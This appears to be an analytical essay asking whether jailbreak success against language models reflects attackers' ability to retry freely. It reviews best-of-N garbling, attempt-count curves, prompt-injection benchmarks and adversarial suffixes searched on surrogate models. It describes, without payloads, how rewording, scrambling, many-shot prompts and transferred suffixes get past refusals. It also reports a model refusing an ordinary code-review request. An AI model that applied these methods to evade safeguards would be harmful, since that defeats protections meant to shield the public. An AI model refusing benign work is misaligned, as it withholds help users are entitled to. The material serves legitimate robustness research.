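# Does language-model value fragility depend on repeated attempts?

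## The reset explanation and what would count against it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that continue text. Companies train them to respond as an assistant with fairly steady values, one that is helpful, mostly honest, and unwilling to explain how to make a nerve agent. But users keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Jailbreaks are evidence of value fragility, the ease with which an input makes a model act against the values it shows by default. One explanation for this fragility is that attackers can start over with a model as often as they like, which nobody can do to a person. If that is right, models may be no easier to corrupt than people, and the difference may be that attackers try far more often.

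Attackers often change only the wording of a request. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher quoted by Willison (2024), gives the example of asking OpenAI's GPT-4 how to end all of humanity. The model refuses, but there are countless other ways to ask the same question, and some of them get an answer. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code with known or planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, which it refused to do. It complied when they instead asked it to "fix this code", a prompt that Fortune (2026) reported was the whole technique.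 The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that test the patches.

People seem steadier than this. A locksmith who refuses to tell a stranger how to open a neighbour's door usually still refuses when the stranger rephrases the question.

### What training puts in, and what a fresh session leaves out

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, after which it can write in nearly any voice, including a poisoner's. The developer then trains it further, in several rounds, on sample conversations and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. These include harmful requests with refusals as the preferred answers, which makes refusals much more likely but not certain. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same request sent twice can get two different answers, and a model that refuses a request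 99% of the time will comply about once in every 100 attempts.

Some companies also run smaller systems called classifiers alongside the model to look for dangerous requests and block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the export-control episode, says that even with classifiers, it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. What the model has to go on in a given exchange is in its context, the text it receives as input. In its developer documentation, Anthropic describes its interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with each new message. (A feature now in beta can store the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request.) The developer can also write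 some of the model's earlier replies and send them as part of the history. Leaving the history out resets the exchange, which means starting again with a target that has no memory of earlier attempts.

### The explanation at full strength

Suppose that a model and a person are equally hard to talk round, so that one well-made message in a hundred works on either of them. The person hears one such message, perhaps two, and grows suspicious. The model gets a hundred, and each of them is the first it has ever seen. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

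1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the chance of giving way at least once is 1% for a single attempt and about 63% for a hundred. The person and the model have the same p, though an onlooker who saw the person hold firm and the model give way would probably attribute the difference to character. If the person's memory were wiped after every failed attempt, the person would also give way about 63% of the time over a hundred attempts.

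Memory matters a lot in this explanation. If a person starts with a 1% chance of giving way, and each failed attempt halves their chance of falling for the next one (the halving is an invented figure, but people do get wary), the chance of ever giving way levels off just under 2%, however long the attacker keeps going.

Researchers who measure jailbreaks know the formula well, mostly as a warning about unfair comparisons. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply it to a published comparison of two attacks on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, which succeeded 89% and 31% of the time. The attack with the higher score was judged on the best of 392 sampled answers to each request, as picked by a scoring program, while the other was judged on a single answer. At p = 1%, as they point out, at least one of 392 tries succeeds 98% of the time, so the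 comparison is weak evidence about which attack is better.

Retrying also works without an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each without changing the wording. An AI judge counted no successes when the model answered each request once, and 25 when it answered each 100 times. They take this as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", which is close to what the reset explanation requires.

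Nguyen and colleagues note that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, where each try builds on the last, or sets of requests that differ in difficulty. For example, if half of the requests have p = 2% and the other half never succeed, the average first-attempt rate (the success rate at k = 1) is still 1%, but a hundred attempts per request now succeed on only about 43% of the requests. Resets achieve nothing where p is zero, so the explanation assumes that a great many of the requests a model usually refuses have a small chance of succeeding on each attempt. It accounts for how often attackers succeed given that chance, but leaves open why the chance exists and how large it is.

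### Leech's argument and Pressman's reply

People have drawn large conclusions from jailbreaks, which is why it matters how many tries stand behind them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how anyone could get a value into an artificial agent so that the agent pursues it as a final goal. JD Pressman, who writes about AI alignment, claimed in 2025 that language models had basically solved this "value loading problem", and that people missed the achievement because they were busy fussing about jailbreaks. The AI researcher Gavin Leech replied that jailbreaks are exactly the evidence that nobody has solved it. His argument is short:

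- Text alone is enough to put any language model into an unaligned mode.
- A system that text alone can put into such a mode has not internalised its values.
- Value loading was about getting the values internalised, so it remains unsolved.

Leech grants that today's models understand human values somewhat and prefer them by default. He calls this weak value preference, and he admits that "internalised" is a vague term.

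Leech's premise about all models is well supported. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that every frontier model remains open to jailbreaking. But *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Leech's premise doesn't reflect this change, because it concerns only whether a model can be jailbroken and not how long that takes an expert.

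The reset explanation challenges the other premise, that anyone who yields to even one of many approaches has not internalised the value. If a person's memory were wiped after each approach and they yielded only on the ten-thousandth, Leech's test would imply that they had not internalised honesty or kindness either. Perhaps nobody has, though it seems more natural to conclude that the test is too strict. Leech makes a similar concession about a different test, whether values survive further changes to a model's weights, saying that humans mostly fail it too. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay about inputs built to fool neural networks, cites work on human perception to argue that people are not perfectly robust either.

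Pressman conceded to Leech that "solved" was an overstatement and that he should have written "generalise" instead of "internalise". He maintained that we now have a usable description of human values inside a machine, and that describing values is different from holding them. He said he can describe the values of people he disagrees with, and that if someone put him in a box and kept wiping his memory, they could also prompt him to describe values, whether or not he shared them.

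The man in Pressman's box betrays nothing and answers the first time he is asked, so the box supplies a picture for the reset explanation but not an example of it. Pressman's other comparison concerns missing parts more than missing memory. He says that if everything on top of his own subconscious were stripped away and the rest were prompted, it too would say nasty things. A complete agent would have something on top that notices a conversation going wrong and ends it. He thinks most possible remedies of this kind have hardly been tried, and he expects jailbreaks to fade as hallucinations (confident false statements) do, until one day people notice that they have become rare. This is a rival to the reset explanation, because a model that lacks such a part should fail on the first attempt.

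### What counts as an attempt

For the formula, an attempt is one message or conversation sent to the target and scored as a success or a failure. Anthropic factors the number of attempts into its draft scale for jailbreak severity. A technique that takes skilled prompting and many retries gets a low score for ease of weaponisation, and one that works on the first or second try gets a high score.

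Before the first scored attempt, though, an attacker may have practised extensively, for example by developing the attack on a surrogate model. Chouldechova and colleagues allow for this by defining the model used to build an attack separately from the model on which it is scored. In their Llama 2 example, the attack with a single scored answer had already gone through 500 steps of optimisation. Those steps ran on the target itself, but an attacker can run the same procedure elsewhere. It then becomes hidden search, meaning trial and error on other targets that k does not include. Confidence tricksters do something similar when they refine a story on earlier victims. Hidden search makes such attacks difficult for either side of the argument to use as evidence. The target saw the attack once and had no memory to lose, which seems to count against the reset explanation, but someone still used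 many retries to develop the attack.

An attacker can also make many attempts without resetting anyone's memory, by trying a new person each time. A fraudster who writes to 100,000 people and deceives 1% of them has a thousand victims. So people seem steady partly because we watch them one at a time, while a popular model faces many users at once and its failures are posted online.

Large samples can mislead in the opposite direction, by making first attempts look like repeated ones. Fortune (2025) reported on 28,000 conversations that University of Pennsylvania researchers held with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Having so many conversations helps estimate how often a first attempt succeeds. A plain request for a way to synthesise lidocaine, a regulated drug, succeeded 5% of the time.

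Even so, unlike copies of a model, the fraudster's hundred thousand people differ from one another, and the gullible ones select themselves by answering. Because the copies are identical, a message that works reliably for one user will tend to work for everyone. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that someone can use repeatedly to get harmful, accurate information out of a model.

### What has failed when an attack succeeds

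A jailbreak can succeed without changing any of the model's values. The model may still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse it. Or it may misclassify the request as harmless, which is a factual mistake like that of a courier who carries drugs because she believes the parcel holds books.

There is some evidence that these failures are separate inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of three open models at the last word of the user's request and at the last of the formatting markers that follow it. Activity at the first point separated requests mainly by whether they were harmful, and at the second by whether the model went on to refuse them. Removing only the markers cut one model's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to about 59%.

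To check that the two signals have different functions, they asked the models whether a given request could cause harm while shifting the models' internal activity along one signal or the other. Shifting it along the harmfulness signal made a model label a harmless request as harmful, while shifting it along the refusal signal generally didn't change the answer. Jailbreaks that used odd strings of added characters or role-play templates mostly suppressed the refusal signal, in some cases while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes reversed the harmfulness signal itself. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading commercial systems, though *HARC* (2026) shows the same separation across five families of models.

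The Fable 5 episode may not fit any of these failures, because the refusal was the odd response on both Moussouris's account and Anthropic's. Moussouris denies that the episode was a bypass and says the request worked because it was a defender's request, the kind that programmers make every day. Anthropic places it in the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block out of caution.

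The distinction matters when comparing models with people, because much human fraud works by deceiving the victim about the facts. A deceived person and a model whose refusal failed while its harmfulness signal stayed high show different weaknesses.

### Where the views come apart

The cleanest test is an attacker's first attempt on a model they have never used, with an attack that was not developed through hidden search. If resets explain most of the difference, the success rate there should be low, close to the rate for people after one comparable exposure, and most successes should come only as k grows. A high first-attempt rate would be strong evidence against the explanation. Leech's argument is harder to test this way because it requires only that some input works, which is consistent with almost any rate above zero. If Pressman is right that models lack brakes, first-attempt failures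 should be common now and decline as developers add the brakes, even if attackers can reset as freely as before.

Long prompts are a bigger problem for the reset explanation. In many-shot prompting, the attacker fills one prompt with example exchanges in which an assistant complies, so that the model continues the pattern. This is a single attempt, however long the prompt, so the formula gives no reason for success to rise with the number of examples. A weak preference for good behaviour does give a reason, because enough contrary text might outweigh it. Thacker suggested in a 2023 post, *Jailbreaking Humans vs Jailbreaking LLMs*, that more context would have the opposite effect. He compared a model to someone alone in a room who takes orders from aliens without knowing what the orders are for, and suggested that with near-infinite context the model would understand its situation and jailbreaks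 would disappear. But he was thinking of context that informs the model, whereas in many-shot prompting the attacker writes the context. A defender of the reset explanation could object that a person would know they had never given those example answers. That is true, but it attributes the problem to a lack of memory in general, not to repeated attempts.

During a long conversation, the model keeps every earlier turn in its context until the context runs out, so it isn't reset. If the reset explanation is right, the model should therefore hold to its values about as well as a person who remembers the same exchange, and might even become more resistant after a few clumsy attempts to change them. Persona drift, in which the model moves away from its default character as the conversation goes on, would be evidence against this. Leech mentions in passing that models may have no values of their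 own and may only simulate characters who have them. If so, we should expect drift, since a long enough conversation can suggest a different character. The reset explanation could survive evidence of drift only if people drifted about as far over conversations of the same length.

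## How success rises with the number of attempts

The simplest test of the reset explanation changes only the number of attempts, keeping the model and requests the same. Jailbreak researchers have run such tests since 2024, and Anthropic now publishes similar figures for its own models. The success rate rises with the number of attempts, but more slowly than the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts when every request has the same p.

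### Ten thousand versions of one request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that slightly garbles a harmful request by scrambling letters, capitalising at random and altering some characters, while keeping it readable. If the model refuses, the program makes a new garbled version of the original and tries again, up to N times. The program doesn't use earlier failures to choose its next attempt, and the model has no record of them, so apart from the garbling this is close to a pure test of resets.

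"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the researchers checked by hand the answers that an automatic grader flagged. Asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests. When the researchers tried 100 garbled versions of each request, at least one version succeeded for 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 versions this rose to 78%. On GPT-4o, 100 versions were enough for half of the requests, at a cost of about $9. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still argue about the shape of the curve relating success to the number of attempts.

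Luck played a large part in these successes. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text prompt again 100 times, it got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time on average (46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro). They also found no pattern in which garblings worked for which requests. So, as the reset explanation holds, the program succeeded mostly because it made many attempts, rather than because it found prompts that work reliably.

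But the garbling also mattered. Five hundred garbled versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 copies of the plain text, depending on the model. The attack even worked reasonably well at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from the model's choice of words. Its success rate on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points at that setting. Much of the variation therefore came from the input, and a model that refuses a request in ordinary type may comply when some letters are capitalized. Resets let an attacker find the versions that work, but they don't explain why those versions work.

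### Where the power law comes from

If all 159 requests had been equally hard, 41% success after a hundred tries would put p at about 0.5%, and more than 99% of the requests would have given way by the thousandth try. After 10,000 tries, 22% of them still had not. Hughes and colleagues fitted the slower rise with a power law. With S for the success rate after N tries, and a and b constants for each model,

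−log S = a · N^(−b)

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a b of about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −log S. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this power law should be puzzling. If each try at a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. Once success is likely, −log S is almost equal to that chance, so it should shrink exponentially, by the same factor with each further try. In the data from the 2024 experiments, they found that individual requests do behave this way. The power law appears only when one averages over requests of unequal difficulty.

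A simple case shows how. Suppose the requests in a test have every value of p between 0 and 1 equally often. The share still unbroken after k tries is the average of (1 − p)^k:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

So 10% of the requests have still not succeeded after 9 tries, and 1% after 99. If every request had p = 50%, which is the same average, only 0.2% would remain after 9 tries. More requests remain when their chances are unequal because the easy ones succeed early, so later tries go mostly to the hard ones.

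The general case works the same way. Let the density of requests near p = 0 be C · p^(b−1), where a smaller b means that more of them crowd up against zero. When k is large, only requests with a very small p are still unbroken, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The unbroken share is then roughly

∫₀^∞ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−kp) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

Substituting u = kp turns the integral into k^(−b) times the gamma function Γ(b), which is constant, so the result is a power law in k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k requires the probabilities to cluster near zero in this way. Meta's Llama 3 8B is the exception, and its results are consistent with the theory. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no such cluster, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

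The derivation applies the reset explanation's formula to requests that vary in difficulty. It does not require a clever attacker or any change in the model over time. Resets achieve almost nothing on the hardest requests, which tend to be the same from one model to the next. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of tries each took, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

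### Doubts about a clean law

Biroli argued in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) that the exponent b is not constant. The experiments used five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most added random noise to the numbers that represent the input, not to its letters. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand tries. Biroli proposes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. Fewer requests then have a p extremely close to zero than a power law requires, so repeated tries break the hard ones sooner. Biroli fitted this version to the first hundred tries on two Qwen models. It predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2, while the best rival was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

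Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to an exponential at high N. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. With only 400 requests, a single hard request eventually accounts for most of the unbroken share, and the curve then follows that request's own exponential.

These curves depend heavily on the grader, because its mistakes accumulate over many attempts, as the model's do. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of refusals as harmful would count 63% of requests as successful after a hundred attempts each, even if the model refused every time. When Biroli had people check the main grader's flags on one model, only 14% of the flagged answers were actually harmful, against 79% for a stricter grader. With stricter grading, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem when they repeated requests unchanged. The share of requests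 that succeeded at least once was 50% according to the AI judge, 80% and 100% according to two other automatic methods, and about 42% according to manual inspection.

An average can also hide how unevenly successes are spread across requests. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent each of 100 harmful requests 100 times to Google's Gemma 2 9B behind different defences. A separate classifier stopped 95.6% of the attempts, while SAGE, a method that has the model assess the request before answering it, stopped 99.8%. SAGE let through about one-twentieth as many attempts as the classifier, but at least one attempt succeeded for 12 of the 100 requests with SAGE and for 10 with the classifier.

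About 440 attempts got past the classifier, but all of them came from the same 10 requests. Those requests succeeded on an average of 44 tries out of 100, and the other 90 requests never succeeded. About 20 attempts got past SAGE, spread over 12 requests. If every request were equally hard, the formula would predict that 99 requests would get past the classifier at least once and 18 would get past SAGE. The actual counts were 10 and 12, so the formula is badly wrong for the classifier and not far off for SAGE.

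Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in how SAGE reaches its verdict. A fixed classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, so resubmitting it doesn't help. SAGE bases its verdict on words the model chooses partly at random, so each attempt samples a new verdict. They also found a mistake in their own early runs. The prompt never varied and the model ran at temperature 0, so the hundred recorded attempts were copies of one attempt. A reset helps an attacker only if chance or a change in the input can alter the next result.

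### Prompt injection by attempt count

The best recent figures come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to divert a model from its user's task by planting an instruction in material the model reads. For example, an email that an assistant is supposed to summarise might contain a hidden instruction to forward the company's private messages. Developers report such tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models.

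The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against the model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. The security firm Gray Swan ran the test, and Anthropic describes its design in the model's system card. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within a hundred. The measured rate is close to this prediction at ten attempts but far below it at a hundred.

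A crude model fits all three numbers. Suppose that 63% of the targets give way with probability 7.5% on each attempt and the rest never do. The model then predicts average success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten, and 63% for a hundred. The shortfall is therefore what we would expect if a substantial share of the targets had lasting resistance, so that another hundred attempts of the same sort would gain the attacker little. But three numbers aren't enough to establish that these targets are immune. A target with a 0.1% chance of giving way on each attempt would also survive a hundred attempts nine times out of ten, and it would probably give way within several thousand.

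The table below shows the same shortfall in other tests. All Claude figures are for models without additional safeguards. The prediction column shows the result of applying the formula to the per-attempt rate as if every scenario were equally hard.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Predicted share broken | Observed share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
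| Opus 4.5, coding | 200 | 0.3% | 45% | 10% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 98% | 63% |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.7% | 31% | 9% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20% |

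The Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat, which also reports that safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1% and that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. The figures for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Successes were most concentrated for Opus 5 on a graphical interface, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios succeeded, all in one scenario. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, the attacker would have broken about nine of them.

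The attacker in the coding and graphical-interface tests was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that adjusts its attacks as it goes. Its later attempts should be better than its earlier ones, which would raise the observed share above the formula's prediction, so the scenarios are probably even more unequal than the table suggests. But if Shade keeps repeating similar failed attacks, a hundred attempts may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent chances.

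Some models' failures are less concentrated. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade for another developer's model, covering harmful requests as well as injection. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any domain. Persistent search eventually succeeded in most scenarios for cyber-attacks, influence operations, general harmful content and injection, but in fewer than half for biology and chemistry. The reset explanation predicts rare success per attempt but eventual success almost everywhere.

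OpenAI's published averages don't establish how much repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, counted per attempt. For indirect attacks, a hundred attempts per environment would compromise about 4% of environments if all the failures came from a few where attacks always succeed, but 98% if every environment had the same chance of failure on each attempt.

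### How much the curves support the reset explanation

The results most strongly support the claim that fragility depends on repeated attempts when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small but not zero. The 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 63% for Opus 4.5 largely reflect the number of attempts the attacker made rather than how weakly either model holds its values.

But resets can't explain why one model is so much weaker than another, because an attacker can reset either one as often as he likes. In the newer Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than fifteen attempts on Opus 5 (2.0%). Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, and that should have favoured the others. Versions of the same model also differ. With 200 attempts per scenario on the graphical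 interface, Shade broke 7 of 14 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 1 of 14 on Opus 5, and the chance of success on each attempt fell from 7.14% to 0.54%.

Resets also don't explain failures that come almost at once. In the browser test, professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) broke 81 of 129 environments on Opus 4.8. About half of all attempts in those 81 environments succeeded, so an attacker would usually need only one or two tries. In each of the other 48, all ten tries failed. The reset explanation applies to cases between these extremes, and the proportion of such cases varies from test to test.

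The per-attempt success rate also depends on the attacker, so it is never a property of the model alone. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 withstood all of Shade's attempts on a graphical interface, and Anthropic said it would build stronger attacks. Attacks then succeeded against the next model, Opus 4.6, in 78.6% of the scenarios. A stronger attacker, rather than a weaker model, may explain some of that increase.

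Another limit is that injection tests measure obedience to planted instructions more than they measure values. Anthropic describes a successful injection as one that the model follows as if it had come from the user. Many of the actions in the Gray Swan scenarios, such as moving money or deleting data, would be proper if the user had asked for them, so a model that carries them out may only have mistaken who was asking. The requests used by Hughes and colleagues, such as one for instructions on making chlorine gas at home, test values more directly, but the results are for models from 2024.

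The attacks in these tests also benefit from earlier practice on other models. Gray Swan built the Opus 4.5 benchmark from attacks that thousands of expert red-teamers had refined against leading models, keeping those that worked on several. The 4.7% success rate for a single attempt on Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't count the extensive work of finding and refining those attacks. The newer benchmark extends a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, and its 1,130 attacks also had to transfer well between models. For the coding test on Opus 5, Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and runs a greater risk of detection with each attempt. An operator who watches for repeated attacks can partly make up for the model's lack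 of memory.

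## Adversarial suffixes and the search done on other models

An operator can only notice repeated attempts on its own model, and some attackers do all their searching on other models. The best-studied example is the adversarial suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a very large automated search for such strings on small open models, where the operators of commercial chatbots could not see it, and then sent the strings to those chatbots. Several of the chatbots answered requests that they nearly always refused without the string.

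### What the search looks for

The search doesn't aim at any particular harmful answer, because a request can have many. Zou and colleagues looked instead for strings that make a model likely to open its reply by agreeing and restating the request. A model that has begun by agreeing will probably carry on, since it continues its own words as it would any other text. For a suffix s, the search tries to minimise

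L(s) = −Σ log p(agreeing opening | request + s)

where p is the probability that a model gives to the agreeing opening, and the sum runs over every request and every model in the search. The program starts from an arbitrary string and changes it a little at a time. It uses gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would alter L, to pick promising changes, then scores a batch of them and keeps the best. This requires access to a model's internal numbers, which open models provide and commercial ones don't.

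Summing over many requests makes a suffix useful beyond the ones it was tuned on. A suffix tuned on one request can exploit quirks of that request's wording. With 25 requests in the sum, a change that helps with one and hurts with the others raises L, so the program drops it. The result is often a universal attack, one input that works for many different requests. A suffix that Zou and colleagues built on Llama 2 with 25 requests also worked for 84% of 100 requests not used in the search.

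Including several models also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the suffix's dependence on quirks of a particular model. This makes the suffix more likely to be a transferable attack, one that also works on a model the attacker didn't use to develop it. In the run with the most models, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while L levelled off. The suffix had apparently started to fit quirks of the models in the search.

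### Which models gave way in 2023

Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers. They made a third using both Vicuna models and two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on five closed models with 388 harmful requests.

| Target | Request alone | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
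|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column gives success rates at k = 4, meaning the researchers tried up to four suffixes on each request, stopping when one worked. The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. For Google's PaLM 2, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, so its figure in the last column allows up to 32 answers per request. The Vicuna figures are slightly high because they show whichever of the two suffixes did better on the target.

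The clearest first-attempt rates come from the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix on the four OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each request got one suffix and one answer, at a temperature of 0. GPT-3.5 complied with nearly half of the requests, GPT-4 and Claude 1 with about a third, and Claude 2 with fewer than 2%. None of these rates depended on retrying on the target model, and the first three are far higher than the 0.6% measured for plain requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later.

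An instruction to agree doesn't explain the suffixes' effect. When the researchers asked the models in ordinary English to start with an agreeing phrase, GPT-4's compliance rate rose only from 8.0% to 13.1%, and Claude and PaLM 2 never complied.

Zou and colleagues thought Claude 2's resistance might be partly due to a content filter in its chat interface, which could have stopped some attacks before they reached the model. They also got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that set up substitutes for the key terms in the request. On GPT-3.5, one of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed, and nearly all the reworded requests worked. A little direct effort on the target model could therefore make a failed suffix attack succeed, but those successes were no longer first attempts.

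### Counting the candidates

Each search ran for 500 steps. If the transfer runs used the same batch size as the paper's other experiments, the program scored 512 candidate suffixes at each step. That makes 256,000 candidates per run and 768,000 over the three runs, all before the first query to a closed model.

The program also scored each candidate on several requests and models. It added a new request only when the current suffix worked on the earlier ones. The total number of scorings is therefore between 2 million, if it used only the first request, and 51 million, if it used all 25 from the start.

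The program scored suffixes by reading off the surrogates' probability of an agreeing opening, without waiting for an answer to judge. These scorings didn't involve the target, and they weren't quite attempts on the surrogates either. Suppose a change to the suffix raises this probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. Someone who sees only the replies will almost certainly get a refusal both times, but the program's score will show the improvement. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes blind, independent tries, so it doesn't describe this kind of search.

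The search for adversarial suffixes may still be mostly trial and error, even when gradients guide it. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted the method to prompt injection and ran it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The attack succeeded about 33% of the time when they picked changes at random, and 25% when they used gradients. The search needed a way to score many candidates, and a surrogate model is ideal for that because it keeps no memory of earlier ones.

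Scoring 256,000 candidate suffixes on four surrogate models seems to have helped the attacker about as much as a few dozen direct attempts on the target would have. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of plain requests. If every new attempt had that chance of success, an attacker would need about 35 attempts per request to match the 47.4% that the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix achieved. The same calculation gives about four attempts for GPT-4. Both estimates are probably too low, since some requests are much harder than others and would take many more attempts.

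The attacker may still prefer to search on the surrogates, because OpenAI can't see a search run on someone else's copy of Vicuna, and the attacker can reuse a finished suffix on further requests without more searching. Averaged over the 388 test requests, the three searches come to about 2,000 candidates per request, fewer than the 10,000 garbled versions that Hughes and colleagues allowed for each of theirs.

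### How suffixes do against newer models

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested suffixes from the same kind of search on 100 harmful requests, with up to 15 tries for each. The suffixes succeeded on 99% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 15% with GPT-4o and 2% with Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests with the same number of tries succeeded on 56%, 7% and 5%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes did no better than plain requests and perhaps slightly worse, though a difference of three requests could easily be chance.

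Since one try can't do better than 15, the suffixes' first-attempt rate was at most 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.

The Adaptive attack is an exception to the steady improvement. Luo and Han tried five attacks that an attacker can develop on surrogates. With Claude Sonnet 4, four of them succeeded on 5% of requests or fewer, but Adaptive succeeded on 44%, compared with only 9% on GPT-4o. A model that resists one transferred attack may therefore still be very vulnerable to another.

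Results for the same target also vary a lot between papers. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded 15.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4. Luo and Han's figure for GPT-3.5 is 99%, so transfer rates must depend heavily on the choice of surrogate, the search settings and the grader, not only on the target.

Hofer and colleagues tested newer models, but with prompt injection rather than harmful requests. They took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. Strings built to work across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and between 22% and 36% on three larger Qwen models. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newest closed models in these transfer tests came out in 2025.

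Hofer and colleagues report settings that imply about 205,000 scored candidates per run, not many fewer than in 2023, so a smaller search doesn't explain much of the decline. They also generated new strings, so the decline can't be due only to companies blocking the ones that Zou and colleagues had disclosed to them.

A much smaller search on GPT-5 itself did better. Another AI model wrote readable instructions and revised them after seeing how GPT-5 responded. The settings allow roughly a hundred candidates per run, and the researchers tried each candidate on 18 practice tasks. The resulting instructions succeeded on 4.7% of attempts, and on 30% of the test cases at least once over four runs. The comparison isn't clean, because readable instructions and nonsense strings may differ in strength for other reasons, but it suggests that a search on the target is far more effective than a search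 of the same size on a distant surrogate.

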